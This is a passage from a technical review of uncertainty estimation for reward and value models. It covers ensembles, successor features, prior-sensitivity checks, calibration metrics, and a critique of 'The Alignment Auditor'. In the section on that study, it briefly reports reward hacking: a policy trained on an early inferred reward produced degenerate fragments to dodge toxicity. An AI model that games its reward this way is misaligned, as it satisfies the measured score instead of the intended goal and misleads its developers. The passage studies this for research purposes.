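For a linear reward head, there is an exact alternative if one knows how the environment responds to actions. Each step's reward is $\theta^\top z_t$, so the value is linear in the same weights:

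$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \theta^\top\psi^\pi(s,a), \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t z_t\Big].$$

The vector $\psi$, called the successor features, is the discounted sum of the features encountered while following the policy. For two actions in the same state, the difference between their successor features replaces $d$ in the formulas for $v_0$ and $v_n$.

In the two-feature example, suppose one action yields text that is one unit more formal than the other, and only that action leads to a termination clause at the next step. The immediate difference is $(1,0)$, with a gain of 1.20 nats. The difference in successor features is $(1,0.9)$, and its variance falls only from 1.81 to 0.90, a gain of 0.35 nats.

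If the two actions instead lead to ten successive steps that differ in the clause, the successor features differ by about 6.5 in that feature, and the gap has a variance of 42. Adding the ten discounted variances as if they were independent would give 4.6. The gain is zero in both calculations, but assuming independence badly understates how wrong the value could be.

### What the members of a value ensemble learn from

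Developers often don't know the environment's dynamics, so they train value networks by temporal-difference learning. The network's target for $Q(s,a)$ is the observed reward plus its own discounted prediction for the next state. Reinforcement learning researchers call this bootstrapping, but it doesn't involve resampling the data.

Each member of an ensemble can use its own next prediction as its target, or all members can share one target. Independent targets carry disagreement back from later states. If the members' predictions at $s'$ have a variance of 1, this contributes a variance of 0.81 to their targets at $s$. Shared targets remove that contribution, so the members disagree at $s$ only about the immediate reward, with a variance of 0.01, and the apparent gain is 2.30 nats instead of 0.10.

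Many methods for offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, trained every ensemble member on the same pessimistic target: the mean of the members' predictions minus their standard deviation, or simply the lowest prediction. This subtracts the next state's uncertainty from the learned value. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that the deduction can turn into a bonus. In very wide networks, a prediction is a weighted combination of the training targets, and some weights can be negative. Suppose a prediction gives weights of 1 and −0.4 to two targets with standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. Shared targets subtract $0.5 - 0.8 = -0.3$, which raises the value by 0.3. With independent targets, the members' deviations are combined before the standard deviation is taken, so the penalty can't be negative. In this example it is 0.94 if the deviations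 are uncorrelated.

Ghasemipour and colleagues then simulated 1,000 small random datasets with linear value models and excluded those on which the iteration could diverge. In 221 runs, at least one penalty had become a bonus. They also compared independent and shared targets on the antmaze tasks, where a simulated four-legged robot must use recordings of undirected runs to learn to cross a maze. On one of the large mazes, their method scored 72.6 with 64 independently trained networks and 46.8 with four. The best earlier result in their comparison was 39.6. Both versions with shared targets failed the antmaze tasks completely, although their code differed from the independent version's by only two lines.

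Separate networks mattered too. Ensembles that shared most of their parameters failed on antmaze under most settings, though such designs do well in ordinary supervised learning. But 64 separate networks trained at about a ninth the speed of one. These control scores from 2022 don't show whether the spread matched the error. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that an ensemble could need an extra penalty on unfamiliar actions when the data came only from experts, so independent targets don't guarantee a usable spread.

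### Getting the spread from fewer networks

The computation that ensembles require still motivates much of the newer work. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the deviation among value functions as posterior uncertainty and uses it to penalise values, but cites the computation needed for separate networks as a drawback. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) aims to get varied value functions from a single network by placing a prior on the distribution that produced the recorded transitions.

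The method of Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, adapts random network distillation to values. A fixed random network $g$ serves as a made-up value function, and the reward that would produce it is

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\,g(s',a').$$

A learner $u$ trains on this reward by temporal-difference learning. If the data cover everything the policy will do, $u$ recovers $g$. Otherwise $u$ differs from $g$, and the squared difference measures the uncertainty.

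Zanger and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of states in which the data contain only action $a$, while the policy under evaluation takes action $b$ in the third state. The learner never gets a target for that action, so its error there stays at the initial value. Each step back multiplies the error by $\gamma$ and the squared error by $\gamma^2$, the same factor as in the uncertainty Bellman equation. With their discount of 0.7, the squared error in the second state is 49 percent of its value in the third, and in the first state it is 24 percent, even though the data cover the actions taken in both. Ordinary random network distillation would show no error in either of these two states.

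For infinitely wide networks, the squared error provably equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained value functions. In grid-world tasks where an agent had to reject assignments it couldn't complete, a single model performed about as well as a large ensemble. Also recording the error before training would give the prior variance needed to calculate the gain, but a single squared error is a very noisy estimate, so one would have to average over many random output heads.

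### Priors that leak into the target

Randomised prior functions, which keep reward ensembles diverse, cause trouble in value models. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, write the value as a trained network $f$ plus a fixed random prior $g$. Substituting this sum into the temporal-difference loss shows that $f$ learns from an altered reward,

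$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,g(s',a') - g(s,a) = r - r_g.$$

Every target therefore includes a random term unrelated to the task, and temporal-difference learning carries the resulting errors back through earlier states. Zanger and colleagues train a separate network on $r_g$, so $r_g$ can't disturb the value estimate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues get a similar separation by splitting $f$ into three parts. One learns the mean value from the real reward, another learns to cancel $g$ on visited states, and the third carries the remainder back from later states.

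They tested the split on a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, with data from one partly trained policy. Across different priors, the split improved both the detection of rarely visited states and the correlation between predicted uncertainty and value error. The correlation matters more here, because a test that labels states by how often the policy visits them gives no credit for flagging a familiar state that leads to unfamiliar ones.

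Diaz-Bone and colleagues get better exploration results by passing back the absolute value of the remainder. This is unsuitable for computing a gain, because errors that should partly cancel add up instead, as standard deviations do in the ten-reward chain. Passing back the signed remainder preserves the distribution of values.

The ensemble's members can also agree on a wrong value. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds the squared distance between the ensemble's mean and its training target to the disagreement. With this sum as the epistemic estimate $\mathcal{E}$ and the estimated noise as $\mathcal{A}$, it replays recorded transitions more often when the expected information gain from one more observation, $\tfrac12\ln(1+\mathcal{E}/\mathcal{A})$, is larger. An agent with ten output heads had a higher median score on 57 Atari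 games with this rule than an otherwise identical agent that prioritised large prediction errors. However, the formula overstates the gain when the estimated quantity is a value. With $\mathcal{E} = 0.82$ and $\mathcal{A} = 1$ it gives 0.30 nats, but replaying the transition from $s$ to $s'$ can't reveal what happens after $s'$. If the value estimate at $s'$ is wrong, the distance to the target doesn't reveal that either, because the target contains the same error.

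### From preference counts to cautious policies

Uncertainty from human comparisons can also enter a value model through the rewards. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) observe that annotators compare some trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions) much more often than others. Their method, UA-PbRL, learns a Beta distribution for the probability that a trajectory beats an average one. Its two parameters act as counts of wins and losses, so the distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate. This distribution guides a reward model that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each step. A value model then learns the whole distribution of total reward, and the policy maximises the average over the worst outcomes.

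In one test, a simulated ant had to reach a goal, and the direct route passed through a risky region. Xu and colleagues compared UA-PbRL with ordinary preference-based learning and with two versions of UA-PbRL that each lacked one component.

| Method | Mean reward | Mean reward, worst tenth of runs | Steps in risky region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference-based learning | −1,815 | −3,092 | 58 |
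| UA-PbRL with a uniform prior | −2,061 | −2,577 | 44 |
| UA-PbRL with a risk-neutral policy | −1,768 | −2,635 | 53 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | 22 |

The full method earned slightly less reward on average but did much better in its worst cases. The version with a uniform prior spent twice as long in the risky region, which suggests that the comparison counts helped. But Xu and colleagues made the region risky by adding random noise to the ant's movements. The noise also made trajectories there more varied, so each received fewer comparisons. A policy that avoids the region may therefore be avoiding aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty or both.

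The learned distribution of total reward doesn't separate the two. Its update also treats a freshly sampled reward and a sample of the later value as independent when it combines them. If ten steps depend on one unknown weight, their errors partly average out in the model, although in reality they would all have the same sign. The spread is useful for cautious control, but it isn't the posterior variance that the gain requires.

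### Adapting the check to values

The entropy formula needs no change, and it still makes sense to compare two options in the same situation, which are now two actions in one state. However, an unknown constant added to every step's reward cancels only if both actions lead to equally long episodes. If one episode lasts one step and the other lasts three, then with the discount of 0.9, the difference between the actions' values includes $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ times the constant. That contribution is uncertain unless the comparisons included trajectories of different lengths.

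The Laplace calculation for a linear head doesn't apply directly to value models. *Priors Matter* (2025) notes that Bayesian value learning usually assumes normally distributed temporal-difference errors, which may not hold in every environment. More basically, the calculation would treat each target as an observed label. With prior and noise variances of 1, a thousand visits to $s$ would yield a gain of 3.45 nats, even if every target contained the same guess about $s'$. O'Donoghue and colleagues instead use the linear-head variance only as the local uncertainty $\nu$ and then add the uncertainty from later states.

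That local term has to include uncertainty about transitions as well as rewards. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) places priors on both in environments with finitely many states, where the posteriors have closed forms. In larger environments, an ensemble with independent targets is more practical, provided its members' predictions before training vary about as much as the returns plausibly could.

Disagreement also has to be measured in the values, not in the network's internal representation. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) study models that predict where a policy will go as a product of two learned factors, which makes it possible to compute values for any reward. Rotating both factors leaves the product unchanged, so separately trained ensemble members can disagree about the factors while making identical predictions. The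 method therefore shares one factor across the ensemble and measures the variance of the resulting values.

A value gap can lose its gain when only the policy changes, whereas a reward gap keeps its gain as long as the reward model and its training data stay the same. Developers therefore need to state which policy each reported value gain assumes and recompute the gain as that policy trains.

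## Running the check on a trained reward model

To check a trained reward model, a developer measures how much training narrowed the reward gaps that matter for a decision, then compares the results with those for gaps where the right answer is known in advance. The calculations come from published work, but combining them into one test for reward models is a synthesis, as the table shows step by step.

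| Step | What the developer does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chooses two responses to one prompt and takes the gap between their rewards | Published: Houlsby and colleagues infer such differences directly |
| 2 | Writes down the prior and fixes its strength before training | Published priors; fixing the strength in advance is part of the synthesis |
| 3 | Computes the variance of the gap under the prior and the posterior | Published for linear heads, adapters and ensembles |
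| 4 | Computes the information gain, $\tfrac12\ln(v_0/v_n)$ | Published formula; its use on reward gaps is part of the synthesis |
| 5 | Sets a threshold from familiar pairs held out of training | Synthesis |
| 6 | Runs controls, including a topic withheld from training | Synthesis |
| 7 | Changes the prior and looks at how far the prediction moves | Published for statistical models; its use on reward gaps is part of the synthesis |

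Which reward gap to check depends on the decision. In best-of-n selection, a useful gap is the one between the top-scoring candidate and a typical one. For a policy in training, it is the gap between a new response and the starting policy's response to the same prompt, because that is what the policy gains by changing.

### A threshold from familiar pairs

The gain threshold that separates data-constrained from prior-driven predictions has to be derived from the model under test, because the gain also depends on the number of comparisons and the scale of the prior.

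To set the threshold, the developer takes held-out prompts from the same source as the training data and computes the gain for a pair of responses to each. With $n$ pairs and the threshold at the $k$-th lowest gain, the gain of a new pair from the same source falls below the threshold with probability $k/(n+1)$. With 999 pairs, a threshold at the 50th lowest gain flags 5 percent of familiar pairs on average, and the actual rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. With 99 pairs and a threshold at the fifth lowest gain, the average is still 5 percent, but the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

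These pairs need no labels, because the gain depends only on their features and the finished posterior. A developer can therefore use thousands of them, but the prompts have to be new. A second pair of summaries of a training article shares most of its content with a pair the model has already learned from, so its gain will tend to be high. A threshold based on such pairs would flag too many ordinary inputs.

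In the two-feature example, every familiar pair differs by a multiple of $(1,0)$ and has a gain of 1.20. Any threshold between 0.30 and 1.20 then passes $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$ and flags $(0,1)$, $(0,0.2)$ and $(1,1)$, but real feature vectors don't separate so cleanly.

### Controls with known answers

The threshold limits false flags on familiar inputs but does not ensure that unfamiliar inputs will be flagged. To check whether they are, the developer needs inputs known to be unfamiliar. The simplest test is to remove one topic from the training comparisons, retrain, and compute gains for pairs on that topic. Retraining is quick for a linear head on stored features, but adapters need a full training run.

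The check should not flag every pair on the withheld topic. If the topic is contracts, the training data may still constrain the reward gap between a fluent summary and a garbled one, as it did for the lease. The control should focus on pairs that differ in something specific to the topic, such as the termination clause. Pairs of fluent and garbled contract summaries are a useful second test, because a check that also flags those is probably reacting to legal vocabulary.

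Adding the topic back to the training data is just as informative. If the two-feature model trains on 40 more comparisons along $(0,1)$ with evenly split labels, the gain for $(0,1)$ rises from 0 to 1.20 and the gain for $(1,1)$ from 0.30 to 1.20. The pairs and the prior are the same in both runs, so the rise must come from the added comparisons, whereas a score that depended only on the length of the feature vectors would not change.

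If the gains on the withheld topic are about as high as those on familiar pairs, the posterior approximation may have lost correlations. The pair with recombined properties from the discussion of mean-field posteriors can reveal this. Otherwise, either the news comparisons carry over to contracts, or the features don't represent how contracts differ. The gain is the same in both cases, so only labelled pairs from the topic can distinguish them. The base model's earlier preference training may also have included the topic.

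### Changing the prior

A prediction that depends on the prior should change when the prior changes. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) developed a general test of this kind in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*. They raise the prior density to a power $\alpha$ close to 1 and measure how much the posterior changes, then do the same with the likelihood. Raising either one to a power above 1 strengthens it. For a Gaussian prior, $\alpha = 2$ doubles the precision, and for the likelihood it has roughly the effect of observing every comparison twice.

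The table shows both changes in the two-feature example with evenly split labels. Percentages give the change in posterior variance.

| Feature difference | Posterior variance | Prior precision doubled | Comparisons counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.091 | 0.083 (−8%) | 0.048 (−48%) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 (−50%) | 1 (0%) |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.04 | 0.02 (−50%) | 0.04 (0%) |
| (1, 1) | 1.09 | 0.58 (−47%) | 1.05 (−4%) |

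The variance depends mostly on the data along $(1,0)$ and entirely on the prior along $(0,1)$. The variance of $(0,0.2)$ is small, but it responds to the prior exactly as the variance of $(0,1)$ does, so the test gives the same result for both. The variance of $(1,1)$ responds almost as strongly, because most of it comes from the clause weight.

The test also covers the predicted mean, which the gain leaves out. If all 40 annotators preferred the formal summary, doubling the prior precision would lower the trained weight from 2.65 to 2.13, and counting the comparisons twice would raise it to 3.18. The size of the preference therefore still depends on the prior. Kallioinen and colleagues found the same dependence in logistic regression, the statistical model behind Bradley-Terry. They fitted a logistic regression to six measurements from each of 200 banknotes, and the measurements perfectly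 separated the genuine notes from the counterfeits. Every coefficient was sensitive to the prior, and most were barely sensitive to the likelihood. Perfect separation can easily occur in reward models when comparisons are few. A linear head with 4,096 features can rank 4,096 pairs perfectly, whatever their labels, if the feature differences are linearly independent.

Kallioinen and colleagues measure sensitivity by the distance between the original and altered posteriors per doubling of $\alpha$, and use 0.05 as the threshold for trouble. For a standard normal, they equate this with a shift in the mean of about 0.3 standard deviations, or a change of about 0.3 in the standard deviation. Doubling the precision of a standard normal prior shrinks its standard deviation by 29 percent, so a reward gap about which the data provide no information would score close to the threshold. For reward gaps,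 it is safer to set the threshold from held-out familiar pairs, as with the gain.

Their method avoids refitting by weighting each existing posterior draw in proportion to $p(\theta)^{\alpha-1}$. This becomes difficult with many parameters. When the data constrain few of $m$ parameters with Gaussian priors, the log prior density varies between draws with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{m/2}$, which is 45 for 4,096 features. Changing $\alpha$ by 1 percent gives log weights with a standard deviation of 0.45, which is manageable, but doubling $\alpha$ would put nearly all the weight on one draw. With 6 million adapter parameters, even the 1 percent change gives a standard deviation of 17. A linear head needs no reweighting, since a developer can refit it and recompute $\Sigma_n$ with the new prior.

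Sensitivity can also reveal a badly chosen prior. Kallioinen and colleagues predicted body fat from 13 measurements, using the same prior for every coefficient. Wrist circumference varied far less than abdominal circumference, so the prior was much more restrictive for the wrist coefficient. That coefficient was sensitive to both the prior and the likelihood. After they scaled the priors to the data, its estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the sensitivity to the prior disappeared. A reward head with one penalty for all features has the same problem if the features are on different scales, and standardising them before fixing the prior prevents it. But Kallioinen and colleagues warn against adjusting priors repeatedly until the warnings stop.

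Power-scaling changes only the strength of a prior. It cannot move the prior's centre or give weight to anything the prior excluded, so a direction that a subspace method leaves out keeps zero variance at every $\alpha$. It also doesn't change the pretrained features, so a developer has to repeat the calculation with another base model to find out how much a prediction depends on them.

### The Alignment Auditor

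In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) made the most direct published attempt to use posterior contraction in this way. They wanted to infer what reward a language model had been trained to pursue, and to know how far to trust the inference. This required models whose true reward was known, so they trained several small language models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 3.2 1B, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. For each prompt, they paired a continuation of about 20 tokens from the detoxified model with one from the original, and always labelled the detoxified model's text as preferred.

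Their reward model is a linear head on frozen features, which are the language model's hidden states averaged over the text and standardised on the training set. The prior is Gaussian with mean zero, the likelihood is Bradley-Terry, and the posterior is a mean-field Gaussian. They split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. After every round they recorded the log determinant of the posterior covariance, which falls as the posterior contracts.

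For Llama 3.2 1B, the log-determinant fell in every round while ranking accuracy improved. Bou and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the data were ruling out rival explanations of the model's behaviour, and say that a rise would indicate conflicting or uninformative pairs. They also inserted irrelevant keywords into texts and found that these texts had higher reward variance. Across texts, reward variance correlated with Mahalanobis distance from the training data at 0.989, which they present as confirmation that the variance detects out-of-distribution inputs.

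Finally, they trained the original model again, using the posterior mean as the reward. With the mean from the first round, the policy learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the means from rounds two to five, its text stayed fluent and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. The version that Bou and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 also covers helpfulness. On that task, the inferred reward ranked 72.5 percent of pairs correctly with Llama 3.2 1B and 72.9 percent with Llama 3.1 8B.

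### Why the posterior contracts whatever the labels are

The fall in the log-determinant would have occurred with any labels. To see why, consider the condition that the best Gaussian approximation $q$ must satisfy. The ELBO is the average of $\log p(D,\theta)$ under $q$ plus the entropy of $q$. *Fixed-Form Variational Posterior Approximation through Stochastic Linear Regression* gives the derivative of the first part with respect to the covariance $V$, a result it credits to Minka and to Opper and Archambeau. As the 2012 paper states it, the derivative is half the average Hessian of $\log p(D,\theta)$. The derivative of the entropy is $\tfrac12 V^{-1}$. At the optimum the two sum to zero, so

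$$V^{-1} = -\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla^2_\theta \log p(D,\theta)\big].$$

For one comparison, the log-likelihood is $\log\sigma(\theta^\top d_i)$ if the first response won and $\log\sigma(-\theta^\top d_i)$ if it lost. Both have the Hessian $-\sigma(\theta^\top d_i)\,\sigma(-\theta^\top d_i)\,d_i d_i^\top$, because swapping the sign only swaps the two factors. The precision after round $k$ is therefore

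$$V_k^{-1} = V_{k-1}^{-1} + \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_q\big[\sigma(\theta^\top d_i)\,\sigma(-\theta^\top d_i)\big]\, d_i d_i^\top.$$

Every term in the sum is positive or zero in every direction. For a mean-field posterior, the same equation holds for the diagonal entries alone, so the variance of each weight falls whenever some pair differs in that weight's feature and otherwise stays the same. Neither conflicting labels nor uninformative pairs cause an expansion. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* explains, in its comparison with the Laplace approximation, that in practice the condition holds only for a finite set of samples from $q$. An expansion in the auditor's algorithm would therefore indicate sampling noise or unfinished optimisation.

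With a linear head and a Gaussian prior, the exact posterior also contracts, meaning that its covariance never exceeds the prior covariance. This follows from the Brascamp-Lieb inequality, which bounds the variance of a distribution whose log density is concave. *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit* (2015) uses the inequality for a similar purpose, and *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (2025) derives a matrix form, in which the covariance is at most the average inverse of the Hessian of the negative log density. Here that Hessian is never smaller than the prior precision, so its inverse never exceeds the prior covariance. The argument does not extend to a deep network, where the log-likelihood is not concave in the parameters and the posterior can expand.

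Labels affect how much the posterior contracts, but correct labels don't contract it more than incorrect ones. The table uses the two-feature example with the Laplace approximation.

| Annotators preferring the formal summary | Trained formality weight | Precision | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 2.65 | 3.5 | −1.24 |
| 30 of 40 | 0.97 | 9.0 | −2.19 |
| 20 of 40 | 0 | 11 | −2.40 |
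| 0 of 40 | −2.65 | 3.5 | −1.24 |

As with the information gain, evenly split labels contract the posterior most. Reversing all the labels reverses the reward but leaves the log-determinant unchanged. If Bou and colleagues had labelled the toxic text as preferred in every pair, their posterior would have contracted just as much in each round, apart from random variation in the optimiser.

This is not a defect in a measure of coverage, because a flag for extrapolation should depend on which comparisons annotators made and only weakly on how they answered. A doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), goes further and proposes a Gaussian posterior with only two levels of variance. The variance is 1 in the null space of the Fisher information matrix, which contains the small parameter changes that leave the training predictions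 unaffected, and 0 in all other directions. The thesis reports that this posterior detects out-of-distribution inputs well. However, contraction should not be treated as evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

### What the log-determinants compare

The log-determinant is also a poor way to compare models of different sizes, because each weight adds its own term to the total. Bou and colleagues report −897 for Llama 3.2 1B and −1,285 for Llama 3.1 8B on the toxicity task, and conclude that the larger model's reward is easier to identify. But the smaller model represents a text by 2,048 numbers, each with its own weight, and the larger by 4,096. If the prior variance was 1, the average information gain was 0.22 nats per weight in the smaller model and 0.16 in the larger. On the helpfulness task, the figures are 0.19 and 0.14. The larger model's posterior therefore contracted less per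 weight on both tasks, although the larger model ranked slightly more pairs correctly.

They also report a log-determinant of −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in five parts. If both runs used all the pairs, the difference must come from the approximation and its optimisation. If the single round used fewer pairs, the difference reflects the amount of data. Pairwise accuracy was 76.0 percent after one round and 75.2 percent after five, while a score for classifying individual texts rose from 0.80 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The mean-field approximation can also inflate the contraction. In the earlier example, where two features always occur together, it gives a log-determinant of −4.8 instead of −3.0.

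### Variance and distance share a factor

The correlation of 0.989 is less informative than it looks. For a linear head with a mean-field posterior, the reward of a text with standardised features $\phi_j$ has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}[R] = \sum_j s_j^2\,\phi_j^2,$$

where $s_j^2$ is the posterior variance of weight $j$. If the features are uncorrelated, the squared Mahalanobis distance is $\sum_j \phi_j^2$. Multiplying all the features by 3 multiplies both quantities by 9. Before any training, every $s_j^2$ equals the prior variance, and the correlation between the two is exactly 1.

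For independent Gaussian features, training can only lower the correlation, which equals $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, where $c$ is the standard deviation of the posterior variances divided by their mean. With the posterior variances of 0.091 and 1 from the two-feature example, the correlation is still 0.77, although the model has learned a great deal about one feature and nothing about the other. A correlation of 0.989 corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.15, which means that training reduced the posterior variances of all the weights by similar amounts. Real features are correlated, however, and a test set that mixes very short and very long feature vectors would push the correlation up even if the variances differed more. In either case, a correlation of 0.989 is consistent with a posterior that adds little information beyond the length of the feature vector.

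The keyword test has the same weakness. In the conference version, Bou and colleagues compare how well three scores distinguish marked texts from clean ones, measured by the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random clean one. Reward variance achieved 0.86 to 0.88, the posterior mean 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier's output 0.55 to 0.58. But inserting a keyword into a 20-token text can shift the average hidden state considerably, and that shift would also affect the variance under the untrained prior. A fair comparison would include this prior variance, or simply the length of the feature vector. Information gain would be a better score to test, because changing only the vector's length leaves it unchanged. If marked texts had lower gains than clean ones, the difference would have to come from what the training pairs covered.

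### What the reward hacking shows

The policy experiment is the auditor's strongest result, since it tests the inferred reward by training a policy on it. The result held over five runs, and the failure after round one was obvious from the output. But the policy's reward used only the posterior mean and not the variance, so posterior contraction could not have directly prevented the hacking. The change after the first round was that the mean was estimated from two to five times as many correctly labelled pairs.

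Reversing the labels in rounds two to five could separate the two explanations. The posterior would still contract in every round, according to the equation for $V_k^{-1}$, but the mean would move towards a reward for toxic text. A policy trained on that mean should do worse after round five than after round one, despite the tighter posterior.

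## Testing whether the flags track error

Flags are useful if flagged predictions are wrong more often than the rest. This is hard to check because nobody can observe the true reward of a summary. Researchers instead compare the model's rankings with held-out human choices, collect many labels for each pair, or use a second reward model to label the pairs, in which case they know the right answer exactly.

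### Calibrated predictions with useless flags

A model is calibrated if about 80 percent of the predictions it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out right, and likewise for every other probability. The expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. To compute it, group the predictions into bins by predicted probability, find the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

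Suppose developers take a reward model trained on news and test it on 750 new pairs of news summaries and 250 pairs of lease summaries. For every pair, the model assigns a probability of 0.8 that the summary it ranks higher is the preferred one. An uncertainty estimate flags a fifth of the pairs. All the numbers are invented.

| Pairs | Flagged | Number | Predicted probability | Ranked correctly |
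|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | no | 600 | 0.8 | 540 (90%) |
| News | yes | 150 | 0.8 | 135 (90%) |
| Leases | no | 200 | 0.8 | 100 (50%) |
| Leases | yes | 50 | 0.8 | 25 (50%) |
| All | | 1,000 | 0.8 | 800 (80%) |

The calibration error is zero because the model ranks 80 percent of all pairs correctly, which matches its average confidence. It is overconfident about leases and underconfident about news, but the two cancel in the average. The flags carry no information about errors, because the model ranks the same share of flagged pairs (160 of 200) and unflagged pairs (640 of 800) correctly.

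Intervals around rewards have the same weakness. They can contain the true reward 90 percent of the time overall, as intended, but do so for all 750 news pairs and only 150 of the 250 lease pairs. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for conditional coverage, which requires the stated rate at each input and not just on average. They prove that their intervals approach conditional coverage as the calibration set grows, if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data and the predicted quantiles converge to the true ones. When a model trained and calibrated on news scores leases, the first condition fails and the second isn't guaranteed.

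### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong rankings

A common measure of how well flags work is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a random positive has higher uncertainty than a random negative, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

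The result depends on what counts as a positive, which is an unfamiliar input in out-of-distribution detection and a wrong prediction in error detection. An example of a wrong prediction is an incorrect click in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a benchmark of models that operate graphical interfaces. The next table compares the flags above with an alternative that flags every lease pair and no news pair.

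| Measure | Original flags | Flag on every lease |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for leases against news | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AUROC for wrong against right rankings | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Share of pairs discarded | 20% | 25% |
| Accuracy on the remaining pairs | 80% | 90% |
| Calibration error before discarding | 0 | 0 |

Flagging every lease identifies unfamiliar inputs perfectly, but it catches only 125 of the 200 errors, and the model ranked half of the flagged pairs correctly. If the model had ranked 80 percent of pairs correctly on both topics, this flag would still have an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting leases, but only 0.50 for detecting errors.

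*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) shows why the two tests can disagree. The best possible score for out-of-distribution detection is the input's probability under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its probability under the familiar one. This ratio depends on neither the labels nor the model's predictions, so a text classifier without access to the reward model could achieve the best possible result.

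Accuracy after discarding flagged inputs is closer to what developers care about, but discarding evenly matched pairs can also raise it. In the two-feature example, annotators split evenly over pairs that differ by $(1,0)$, so any model will rank about half of them correctly. Discarding these pairs would raise accuracy even though the data determine the gap well (a gain of 1.20 nats). So it makes sense to compare any uncertainty estimate with a simpler rule that discards the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps. In *probly* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, ensembles clearly outperformed a single ordinary network at recognising images from outside the training distribution, but not at choosing which predictions to discard.

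Paplhám and colleagues recommend testing epistemic uncertainty against regret, the part of the expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Regret leaves out label noise, so measuring it requires knowing how noisy the labels are. They therefore compared 14 methods on datasets in which many people had labelled each image. Some methods that ranked near the top on one task ranked near the bottom on another, and each task's ranking was stable across random seeds. They also prove that when a developer limits both the total loss and the regret on accepted inputs, the best score is a weighted sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, with at least as much weight on the epistemic part.

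Measuring regret for a reward model would take many annotators per pair. If the true preference probability is 0.5, the share of ten annotators who choose the first response has a standard deviation of 0.16. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 100 annotators.

### How high a rank correlation can go

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the ranking of predictions by uncertainty agrees with their ranking by size of error. Even correct uncertainties give a correlation well below 1, because a wide posterior makes a large error more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

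Suppose half of the gaps in a test set have a posterior standard deviation of 0.30, like $(1,0)$, and the other half have a standard deviation of 1, like $(0,1)$. If the errors are independent draws from these distributions, a gap from the first, well-covered half has a larger error than one from the second half 19 percent of the time. The rank correlation between standard deviation and absolute error is then 0.54, even though the variances are correct and differ by a factor of 11.

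The correlation also depends on the test set. If every gap had the same true variance, no method could average a correlation above zero. A low correlation on familiar inputs may therefore mean only that the training data cover them all about equally well.

### Gleave and Irving's oracle

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of reward-model ensembles. They trained the ensembles on human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, starting from small versions of the Gopher language model (117 million to 1.3 billion parameters). Each member was a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialised final layer, and training updated the whole network. To bootstrap the data, they gave each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2 for each member.

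Gleave and Irving's first experiment used the 417-million-parameter model for active learning, in which the model selects its own training data. At each step, it scored 16 random comparisons and selected the one that seemed most informative for labeling, up to 4,096 labels in total. They tried three selection rules. One chose the pair whose predicted probability was closest to even, and another chose the pair on which the ensemble members disagreed most. The third, Thompson sampling, followed the rewards of one randomly chosen member. Over five training seeds, none did significantly better than choosing at random.

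Poor uncertainty estimates could have caused this result, but so could poor selection rules or comparisons that were all about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore trained one reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle labeller. They drew new labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities, so they knew exactly how noisy each label was, and trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons with those labels. They measured each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predicted probabilities and the oracle's. This is essentially the regret that Paplhám and colleagues later recommended, with the oracle in place of human annotators.

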